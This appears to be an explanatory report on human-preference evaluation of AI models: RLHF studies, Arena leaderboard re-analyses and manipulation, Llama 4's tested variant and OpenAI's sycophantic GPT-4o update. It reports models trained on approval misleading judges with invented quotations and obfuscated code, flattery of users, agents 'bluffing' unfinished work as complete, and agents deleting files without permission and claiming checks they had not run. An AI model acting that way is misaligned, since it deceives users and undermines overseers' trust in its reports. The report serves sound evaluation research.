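Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They used tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of an average of 34 hidden tests.

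The researchers trained small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, in three ways:

- on the reading task, with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes;
- on the reading task, with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments;
- on programming, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests, which approximated the simple checks that people ran in a pilot study.

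Thirty-five freelancers then judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether the model had been trained. The freelancers had three minutes and the full passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code with their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed:

| Training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
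|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second row, judges choosing between two answers did worse than chance after training. A larger panel wouldn't have helped, because if each judge has a 70% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of 11 independent judges accepts it about 92% of the time.

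Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so the judges weren't trying less hard. In every setup, the error rate rose for at least 71% of judges, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Readers found the trained model's invented quotations and statistics more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the judges' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests, but its errors were easier to catch.

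#### The dispute over the training setup

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in that paper's code. During training, the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. On the programming task, the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

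The researchers repeated the reading experiment with the Arena-based reward model and a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the full passages. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened passages, Llama 3.1 learned almost nothing, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

The original paper's first author defended leaving out the passages by pointing out that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help that the reward model lacked.

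Their objection is convincing about the cause. When neither the model nor the reward model training it can see the evidence, the model has little to learn except persuasion. The original experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people. But the human judges did have the passages and still accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers, a finding that doesn't depend on how the model became persuasive.

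Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment or the programming task. Their results show that a stronger model with proper information can become more accurate under this kind of training, but not whether people would be better or worse at spotting the 28% of answers that were still wrong.

### What helps judges

More time should help when judges have too little. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,800 words, so to finish it in three minutes, a judge would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute. The correct answers in that experiment came from panels of three to five people with no time limit, which suggests that careful readers can do the task. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so we can't tell from their study how much a longer limit would have reduced the errors.

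The programmers could run the code, but this helped less than one might expect because their own three to five tests missed faults that the hidden tests caught. An independent set of tests is a much better safeguard because it doesn't rely on the judge to think of the case that fails.

Automated lie detection did little better than chance on the models from this experiment. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise incorrect programs. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Researchers have also proposed giving judges an AI critic or having two AI systems debate in front of them, but Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

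Removing weak preferences makes the data more consistent but leaves much less of it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model on only the clear preferences, 291 of 821 judgments. The model's accuracy on these was 72.8%, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without special training. However, when two systems are nearly equal, an evaluator most needs the close calls that were removed.

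#### Correcting for style

An evaluator can also correct for style after the vote. Suppose two systems are equally good, voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and system A gives the longer answer in 90% of pairs. A then wins

$$0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4=58\%$$

of the votes, a lead of 56 points on Arena's scale. Looking separately at the pairs where A's answer is longer and those where it is shorter gives win rates of 60% and 40%. Their average is 50%, which correctly shows no difference in quality.

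The correction fails if A's answers are always longer, because the effect of length can't then be distinguished from the effect of quality using the votes. If A's answers are longer because they are more complete, the correction removes credit that A deserves. Correcting for length or formatting also would not have revealed the invented quotations in the reading task.

#### Questions with known answers

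To find errors of that kind, an evaluator can include some pairs whose correct verdict is known, as Shah and colleagues did with circles and cities. If judges choose correctly on 70 of 100 such pairs, their true accuracy on pairs like these is probably between 60% and 78%. The test pairs need to contain the kinds of flaw that matter and come from the system under evaluation. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, test items from the untrained models would have led an evaluator to overestimate how well the judges caught the trained models' mistakes.

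## Re-analyses of public leaderboard votes

Arena publishes samples of its votes, so outsiders can refit the scores and check how much they depend on particular votes, languages or competitors. The votes support only the claim that Arena's order is unreliable among systems with similar scores. Several research groups have drawn stronger conclusions from such checks, calling the rankings fragile, misleading or easy to manipulate, but the most dramatic figures come partly from near-ties and small samples.

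### Deleting the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for a small set of votes whose removal would change which system comes first. Nobody can try every set, because there are more than $10^{194}$ ways to pick 57 votes out of 57,000. Their method estimates the effect of each vote instead:

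1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take the leader and its closest rival. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between their scores would change without it.
3. Delete the votes that favour the leader most, fit the model again and check whether the rival has overtaken the leader.
4. If it hasn't, try the next-closest rival.

A vote has more influence if its result is surprising. If a system has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up. The refit in step 3 confirms every reported change, but the search may miss a smaller set of votes that would produce the same change.

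Their main sample had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Deleting two of them, or 0.003%, moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes it had lost to a far weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Deleting three votes changed the membership of the top five. Other datasets needed more deletions:

| Dataset | Judges | Deletions that change first place | Share of votes |
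|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a similar search on the same Chatbot Arena votes and found that deleting five votes, or reversing three, changes the leader. Like Huang and colleagues, they needed 92 deletions on MT-bench, but they needed 179 on WebDev Arena, where Huang and colleagues needed 18. Both searches are approximate, so each count is an upper limit on the smallest number needed to change the leader.

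Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking may be harder to overturn because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. But part of the difference comes from the number of models compared. MT-bench has only six, so the average model takes part in a third of all votes, compared with one in 32 in the Chatbot Arena sample. Overturning the same lead therefore takes a share of the votes about 11 times as large on MT-bench. Most of the remaining difference may come from the size of the lead, since Huang and colleagues find that close scores are the easiest to reverse. The result doesn't show that an individual expert vote is more reliable than an individual crowd vote.

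#### Was first place ever settled?

A defender of the leaderboard can reply that the two GPT-4 models were practically tied, and that deleting the votes that change the ranking most is weak evidence of how ordinary errors would affect it. An experiment in Huang and colleagues' appendix supports this reply. When they deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader stayed first in 77% of 100 trials, compared with 97% when they deleted 0.1%.

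These two figures imply that the lead was very small. Deleting a small random share $f$ of the votes typically moves the gap between two scores by about $\sqrt f$ of its standard error, so deleting 1% moves it by about a tenth of a standard error. For the leader to lose first place in 23% of those trials, its lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. The trials that deleted 0.1% give nearly the same answer, 0.06. A lead that small is almost no evidence that the first model is better than the second, and any conventional confidence interval for the gap would include zero.

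Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a small percentage of the votes. Suppose two systems meet $n$ times and the leader is ahead by $z$ standard errors. Deleting about $z\sqrt n$ of the leader's wins ties the two systems. Deleting about 200 wins from 10,000 votes (2%), or about 2,000 from a million (0.2%), therefore erases a lead that just reaches significance. The percentage shrinks as votes accumulate, even when the evidence for the lead is equally strong.

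Huang and colleagues answer that Arena's interval-based ranks are also fragile, since deleting 29 votes changes which models share first place on Chatbot Arena. But that deletion only added a model to the tie, which can happen after a tiny shift if two intervals almost overlap. Oyarhoseini and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires the lower model to move ahead with no overlap between the intervals. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but was still possible in several datasets within the permitted 5% of votes.

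Their better argument is that confidence intervals assume independent votes, but real voters return and make correlated mistakes. Arena's data give this some support. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports that the variance of results around the model's predictions was 1.71 times what independent voting would produce in the 2024 log, and 1.13 times in a smaller 2025 release. Intervals from the simplest textbook formula would have been about 24% too short for the 2024 log and 6% too short for the 2025 release. Arena's sandwich formula allows for errors in the Bradley–Terry model, but it doesn't account for people who vote repeatedly.

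In MIT News' *Study* (2026), senior author Tamara Broderick suggests that some influential votes came from mis-clicks or inattention. That is plausible, but genuine votes also include upsets. A model with a 95% chance of winning should lose one vote in 20, and deleting only its losses would inflate its score. The method is therefore good for finding votes to inspect, but the ranking after the deletions is no more trustworthy than the original.

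### Disagreement across languages and tasks

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue that a single ranking averages away real disagreement between groups of users. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from one Arena data release, covering 52 models and 116 languages.

The paper begins with votes that cancel each other out. If 64 people prefer A to B and 36 prefer B to A, the 36 votes for B offset 36 of those for A, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel. According to the abstract, nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes cancel in this way, but the main text gives 72.28%, which is closer to three-quarters.

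Both figures sound worse than they are. A cancellation rate of 72% corresponds to an average majority of 64%, the majority expected from a 100-point rating lead. If voters chose at random, about 90% of votes would cancel, given an average of 67 votes per pair. The cancellation rate also can't distinguish groups with opposite tastes from a single group whose members judge noisily.

The paper also understates the differences between the leading models. On 4 May 2026, the top 50 models on Arena's website were within 50 points of one another, and Moondra and colleagues convert this gap to a win probability of 0.53. They define the scale with powers of 10, as Arena does, but their conversion table uses powers of $e$:

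| Gap in points | Win probability in the paper | Win probability on Arena's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The leader should therefore win 57% of its votes against the model in 50th place. This advantage is modest, but a few hundred direct votes would be enough to detect it, so the abstract's description of the two models as "statistically indistinguishable" is wrong.

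Another of their tests measures how often the ranking gives the actual winner of a vote at least a 70% chance, which happens in only 10.3% of votes. But a 70% chance requires a lead of 147 points, and Arena often pairs models with similar scores. If voters prefer one model to another 57% of the time, a ranking that predicts 57% is exactly right but never passes this test.

#### Do small groups exaggerate the differences?

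Moondra and colleagues' main claim is that voters agree much more once the data are split by language. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to every language, language family, task, and combination of language and task with at least 50 votes. They report that grouping by language makes the spread between the best and worst scores about a hundred times as large, which they take as a sign of agreement.

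Small samples can produce the same result. If a group casts 50 votes on 52 models, each model appears fewer than two times on average. A model that won its only vote gets an infinite score unless the software caps it. Fifty votes also form few closed loops, and without a loop some ranking will agree with every vote, even if the voters chose at random. The size of the effect is also suspicious, because even if the ordinary spread were only 100 points, a spread a hundred times as large would imply odds of $10^{25}$ to one that the best model beats the worst.

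The pattern across groups fits this explanation. The ten task categories are large, and their rankings are about as flat as the overall one, while the small groups that combine a language with a task give some of the most extreme predictions. Moondra and colleagues also scored each ranking on the same votes used to fit it, which favours overfitted rankings. Language groups had wider spreads than random groups, which supports their findings, but this comparison is fair only if the random groups were equally small.

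They then chose five of these rankings and found that, for over 96% of votes, at least one of the five gave the winner a high enough chance. The overall ranking managed this for 21%. They conclude that most users belong to one of five "preference clusters". However, five random orderings with large gaps between the models would do just as well. Each would be right about half the time, so at least one would be right for

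$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^5\approx97\%$$

of votes. The high coverage therefore isn't evidence that the clusters exist.

Some groups lack the comparisons needed to rank every model. Among Italian prompts for creative writing, voters preferred one version of Llama 4 to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an Amazon model, but nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fitted ranking still put all four in order. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that they can't separate differences between people from inconsistency within a person, because the data don't identify voters.

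Differences between kinds of prompt do seem to be real, though. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* sorted the prompts in the same release into 20 topics and checked where each model did better or worse than its overall score predicted. Versions of the same model tended to do well or badly on the same topics, with a correlation 0.34 higher than for unrelated models, which chance alone wouldn't produce.

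To find out how much language matters, researchers could fit a ranking to some of each language's votes, use it to predict the rest, and repeat this with random groups of votes of the same size. Until then, someone choosing a model for Thai users has good reason to look at Thai votes, but should trust the resulting ranking only if there are enough votes on each pair of closely ranked models.

### Insincere votes, chosen prompts and added systems

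Disagreement between groups also creates an opportunity for cheating, because anyone who can change the mix of votes can change the ranking. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated several kinds of manipulation on over 100,000 published Arena votes covering 55 models. They added at most 10,000 votes or ten systems and recorded the largest rise in rank for any model:

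| Manipulation | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Votes that misstate the voter's preference | 20 places |
| Prompts that suit one system | 15 places |
| Extra systems that change the competition | 15 places |
| Chosen prompts and extra systems together | 45 places |

The combined figure excludes insincere votes and is exceptional, because only nine models rose by more than ten places under the combined manipulation. Insincere votes lifted 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places, but models already near the top were harder to move.

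The cause is the voting rule, because a Bradley–Terry fit in effect ranks systems by their Borda score, which is their average win rate against the other systems. A system's position therefore depends on which other systems take part and how its rivals do against them. Suppose B beats A 55% of the time, A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. B ranks first if only A and B are compared. Adding C gives A an average win rate of 67.5% and B 62.5%, so A ranks first even though voters' preferences between A and B haven't changed. Insincere votes can therefore help a system even in comparisons that don't involve it. Choosing prompts can also change the ranking, because each vote counts equally and submitting many prompts on one subject gives that subject more weight.

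If every vote followed the Bradley–Terry model, adding C should not change the order of A and B. The rises from added systems must therefore come from departures from that model or from chance, and the simulation probably exaggerates the part due to chance. Each added system was a copy of an existing one, with the same recorded votes. With only about 70 votes per pair on average, a system could have a lucky run of results, and ten copies made that run count eleven times. A real new system would receive new votes, in which the luck would mostly disappear.

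The simulation of chosen prompts has the same weakness. For each model, the researchers picked the language in which it ranked highest, with a minimum of only 20 votes, and added copies of votes in that language. With so few votes, some of these high ranks may have been due to chance.

A test on existing data gives a more reliable idea of how much rankings depend on which models are included. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and refitted the scores. This moved other models by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some of these shifts, but not all.

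Ranks also make the changes look larger than they are. The researchers found that a model was easiest to move up the ranking when many others were within 50 points above it. On Arena's board in May 2026, 50 models were within a 50-point range, so rising 20 places would take about 20 points on average. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins 53% of the votes between them instead of 50%.

#### How hard is it to protect a leaderboard?

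The number of false votes needed for a given rise grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text board had over nine million votes in November 2026, so matching the simulated 10% would take more than 900,000. The specialised boards, some with about 100,000 votes, are much easier targets. Reordering models with close scores may also take far fewer false votes. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Rui Min and others in which a few hundred rigged votes, added to 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking.

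As defences, Fleisig and colleagues propose verifying voters, looking for people whose votes consistently help one model, discouraging visitors from viewing many pairs without voting, and limiting the number of similar models that one developer enters. They also propose grouping prompts by subject or language and giving each group a fixed weight, so that extra prompts of one kind have little effect. Someone would then have to decide how much each group counts, which Arena's visitors now determine through the prompts they submit.

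They also tested a voting rule that ranks the models by their head-to-head results and gives wins by the model at rank $r$ a weight of $1/r$, blended with the usual equal weights. This cut the largest rise from added systems from 15 places to eight, but slightly increased the average possible rise, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The new weights also change the ranking when everyone votes honestly. Some real-world evidence for the idea comes from Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and Nauru, which uses a version with weights of $1/r$. Political scientists have found people trying the same tactics in both countries, apparently with much less success in Nauru.

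Arena already has some protection besides its filter for unusual voters. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a listed model to be publicly available, stay accessible for at least 30 days and collect at least 1,000 votes. Those rules make entering ten copies of a model expensive and easy to notice. Arena also reweights votes to correct for uneven sampling, but the scores still depend on which models are in the pool.

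### Agreement with other measures

Three checks suggest that Arena's scores are repeatable. Arena reports that when a developer submits the same model twice, the two scores agree within their confidence intervals. In January 2026, the site began applying its vote filters more consistently and recorded only minimal changes in the rankings. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* corrected the Bradley–Terry model for its errors on related models, and the order barely changed. None of these checks would detect a systematic error that most voters share, because the error would affect both of the results being compared.

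Repeatable scores can still leave ranks uncertain. If a model has 1,000 decisive votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, the 95% interval around its score extends about 22 points on either side. On a leaderboard with 50 models within 50 points, that interval can cover most of them. Arena prints a rank spread that shows this uncertainty, but readers who look only at the order of the names will miss it. Outsiders can check the calculation by running LMArena's released code on the published votes.

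Comparisons with other judges give moderate support. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* notes that Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed with expert judgment. Their study dates from 2024, and the persuasive errors in Wen and colleagues' experiment are a reason to repeat the comparison with experts as models improve.

Rankings produced by AI judges only partly match Arena's. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) had an AI judge compare many systems with a fixed reference system, then compared the resulting ranking with Arena's. For a dozen choices of reference, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was between 0.43 and 0.54, so the two rankings put roughly 71–77% of pairs in the same order. Unrelated rankings would agree on half. The rankings based on a fixed reference were much closer to the one the AI judge produced by comparing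 all pairs, with a tau between 0.91 and 0.96.

The disagreement isn't necessarily Arena's fault. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

In July 2026, Arena itself published the clearest evidence of what the votes miss, a check of more than 1.3 million factual claims from about 130,000 battles on its text board. AI agents with web search estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena calibrated these estimates against verified examples. About 87% of the claims were true. Answers contained five claims on average, and if errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim.

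Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual, and Arena calls the two signals "largely orthogonal". Most of the top models lost points when factual accuracy counted for more. The correlation is weak partly because a model that makes no claims never loses on Arena's accuracy measure, even when its answer is useless and voters have good reason to reject it. Still, a high position on the ordinary leaderboard is poor evidence that a model gets its facts right.

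Arena now offers an optional ranking that combines the two signals, with a default weight of 25% on accuracy. The votes don't determine how much accuracy should count, and a hospital would probably choose a higher weight than a novelist would.

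## Decisions that rested on preference signals

Companies use votes and similar signals to decide which models to release and how to advertise them. In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 with an Arena score from a different version of the model. Later that month, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT partly because test users liked it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Arena has since started to score AI agents on measures other than votes.

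### Private tests before Llama 4

A developer can enter unreleased models on Arena under code names, look at the scores and release only the variant it prefers. To find out how common this was, Singh, Nan and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They attributed 10 private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

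The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena didn't dispute the count of 27. It replied that every developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow multiple variants, so the old version evidently didn't make this clear.

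#### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, about the precision that 1,200 decisive votes give. Some variants will score too high by chance and others too low. The developer publishes the highest score, which is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true one:

| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
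|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A 20-point excess can move a model up many places on a crowded leaderboard. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this excess, because the formula assumes that nobody chose the model for its high score.

Arena accepts that testing many variants and publishing only the best one inflates its score, but disputes by how much. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and report in one passage that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. These results can't both be right, because the first requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and estimates the bonus at about 11 points after 50 tests with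 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. If voters pick no winner about a third of the time, and those votes count as half a win, 3,000 votes give a standard error of 5 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants will score 11 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Arena is right, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but Singh and colleagues are also right because a developer can exploit noise of that size by publishing the higher score.

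Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked. It would be weaker evidence if the researchers picked these two versions from a larger set.

We can't tell from this how much luck added to Llama 4's score, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants or the number of votes behind them. The 20-point figure applies to 27 equally strong variants, and Meta's presumably differed in strength.

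#### What fresh votes remove

Votes cast after the developer has made its choice can't have influenced it, so a score based only on those votes is free of the selection bias. If Arena also keeps the old votes, the bias shrinks in proportion to their share of the total. A 20-point excess from 1,200 old votes falls to 10 points after 1,200 new votes, and to 2 points after 10,800 new votes.

In its 2025 reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Its April 2026 policy covers any model tested before release but requires only "enough" fresh votes. Discarding the earlier votes and starting the count again would be cleaner. Arena's log shows that in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but gives no reason.

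Fresh votes don't remove the part of the advantage that comes from real differences between the variants. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement again has a standard error of 10. The best measured score will then be about 45 points above the family's average. Roughly 36 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and the other 9 are luck. With fresh votes, its lead would shrink to about 36 points.

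Arena says that helping developers find their best model is good. This defence is fair if the variant they choose also serves its eventual users better. If that variant won because it was chattier or sounded more confident, new voters will like the same traits and its score will stay high.

#### Training on the voters' tastes

Private testing also gives developers training data, because they receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Arena complained that the paper said open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when Arena's own statistics put the share at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The paper's published version lists 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, a total of 38.6%.

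The researchers trained models with different amounts of such data to measure its value. Increasing its share of the training mix from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by an AI judge, and that the result therefore shows nothing about human votes.

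That objection is weaker now that Arena itself has published a similar result. In October 2026, Arena reported that training on five million of its votes, combined with rewards based on written criteria, had moved the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live leaderboard. This shows that a developer with access to the votes can train a model to win more of them, though the images may have looked better to other people too.

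#### The Llama 4 that voters saw

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, it said "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1,417 points on Arena, enough for second place. The version people could download was a different model. Arena said publicly that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised for human preference. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, more than 100 points lower.

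Luck in testing 27 variants can't explain a gap that large. The votes for the experimental model probably reflected voters' opinions of it accurately, and more votes would have confirmed its high rank. The error was treating those votes as evidence about a different model. Test results can certify a system only if it is the one people will use, and Singh and colleagues note that Arena's rules didn't guarantee this at the time.

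If a model joins the leaderboard before its general release, Arena now requires written confirmation that the tested and released versions are identical, and it removes the model if they differ. It hasn't adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, which was to publish every score, including those of abandoned variants. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model and receive the results privately. Without the number of variants and their scores, readers can't calculate how much of a new model's lead is due to luck.

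### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version soon proved too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week after the release, says that it flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

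#### How the signals added up

ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI says that the update used these marks as an additional reward signal in training, and that they probably favoured agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

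Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the original reward for a flattering reply is 0.20 lower than for a candid one. One change adds 0.15 in the flattering reply's favour, and another adds 0.10. The candid reply still scores higher after either change alone, so a developer who tests them one at a time will approve both. Together, they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05, and training pushes the model towards it.

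#### What OpenAI knew before the release

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs automated tests, asks experts to try the model and then gives it to a small group of users. For this update, the automated tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts thought the model felt slightly off, but their comments were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. None of the tests required before release measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

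The company relied on the favourable numbers despite a few people's unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was an A/B test, in which the company gives different versions to different groups and compares the groups' behaviour. Unlike someone comparing two replies, each user sees only one version and can't notice that the other would have been more candid. A thumbs-up is a crude absolute score for a single reply, not a comparison, and only a minority of users bother to click. OpenAI says it also looks at side-by-side preferences during such tests, but it hasn't published separate results for each measure, so we can't tell from this case whether pairwise votes would have given a better warning.

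Replacing comparisons with absolute scores isn't enough if the scores measure the wrong thing. Suppose 10,000 people try each of two versions of a model, and the share who are satisfied rises from 70% with the old version to 73% with the new one. The difference is 4.7 standard errors, so the company can be nearly certain that people like the new version more. But if some of them are satisfied because the model endorsed a reckless plan, the test still counts them as successes. A larger test wouldn't remove this error, because it is systematic.

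OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can give a thumbs-up to a reply that later leads them to a bad decision, and the rating will record only their initial approval.

#### What changed

OpenAI said that it would add tests for flattery to its release process, give more weight to experts who try a model by hand, and offer some users an optional early trial. The most important change is that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block an update even when the A/B tests look good.

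These accounts are unusually frank, but they come from the company that made the mistake. They also contain no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the users' preference was or how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI's description of the decision is better evidence than its explanation of the cause, because the company knows what it decided, but its explanation was only an early assessment.

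### Scoring agents without votes

Votes on pairs of answers suit short questions better than tasks that take an agent an hour. In Arena's Agent Mode, a user hands over a whole job, such as building a website, and a single agent works on it with tools like web search and a command line. Arena launched a leaderboard for these agents on 4 June 2026. It now combines four signals with equal weight, and until November it included a fifth:

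| Signal | What Arena counts | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| Task Completion (at first "Confirmed Success") | The last approval or disapproval the user clicks for a task | The user |
| Praise vs Complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbers complaints | The user, through messages |
| Steerability | How well the agent's replies satisfy the user, with repeated corrections counting more | The user, through reactions |
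| Bash Reliability | Commands that fail through the agent's own mistake | An AI judge |
| Tool Hallucination (retired) | Calls to tools that don't exist | The record of the session |

"Hallucination" here means calling a tool that doesn't exist. An agent could make up every statistic in a report and still get a perfect mark if it called only real tools. Arena retired the signal on 18 November because leading models now rarely make that mistake, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of Arena's announcements.

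#### From sessions to a score

Arena assigns each new session to a random model and doesn't reveal which one, even after the user has given feedback. This makes the comparison a randomised experiment, so a model can't look good merely because people choose it for easy jobs. (If a reply is likely to fail, the system may switch models in the middle of a session.) For each signal, Arena calculates what it calls the net improvement, which in its usual form is

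$$\text{net improvement}_m=\bar Y_m-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\bar Y_k.$$

Here $\bar Y_m$ is the average outcome in sessions run by model $m$, and $M$ is the number of models. The calculation corrects for unequal chances of selection and gives recent sessions more weight. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, the resulting scores require no assumption about how people choose between two answers.

The result is still relative. If three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, their net improvements are +10, 0 and −10 points. When a fourth model that completes 80% joins, the first three models' scores fall to +5, −5 and −15, although none of them has got worse. On 18 November Arena began to measure scores against a set of established models, so new models no longer shift the others' scores in this way. Readers can also switch to the raw scores, which are closer to the absolute measure a buyer needs.

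Random assignment keeps a comparison fair only if the comparison includes every session. The first version of Steerability counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent. Suppose one agent makes mistakes in 10% of tasks and repairs half of them, while another makes mistakes in 40% and repairs three-quarters. The second agent has the better repair rate, but it leaves mistakes unrepaired in 10% of tasks, compared with 5% for the first. Arena corrected this flaw on 30 September. On 12 October it corrected a similar flaw in the command-line signal, in which agents had received no credit for avoiding errors. Many models' scores shifted after the second correction.

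Three of the four remaining signals depend on what the user thinks of the work. They come from longer and more realistic tasks than votes do, but they share the weakness of OpenAI's thumbs-up data. An agent that does most of a job and reports that it has finished may well get an approval click and praise. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing".

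#### The Alignment Index

The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, looks for failures of this kind. Arena defines three:

- An unauthorised action goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted.
- A false attribution credits the user with something that the evidence contradicts, such as a choice the user never made.
- A deceptive completion is a claim that a task is finished when it isn't.

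The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena placed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best and reported that newer generations did better. It also found that leading models had deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

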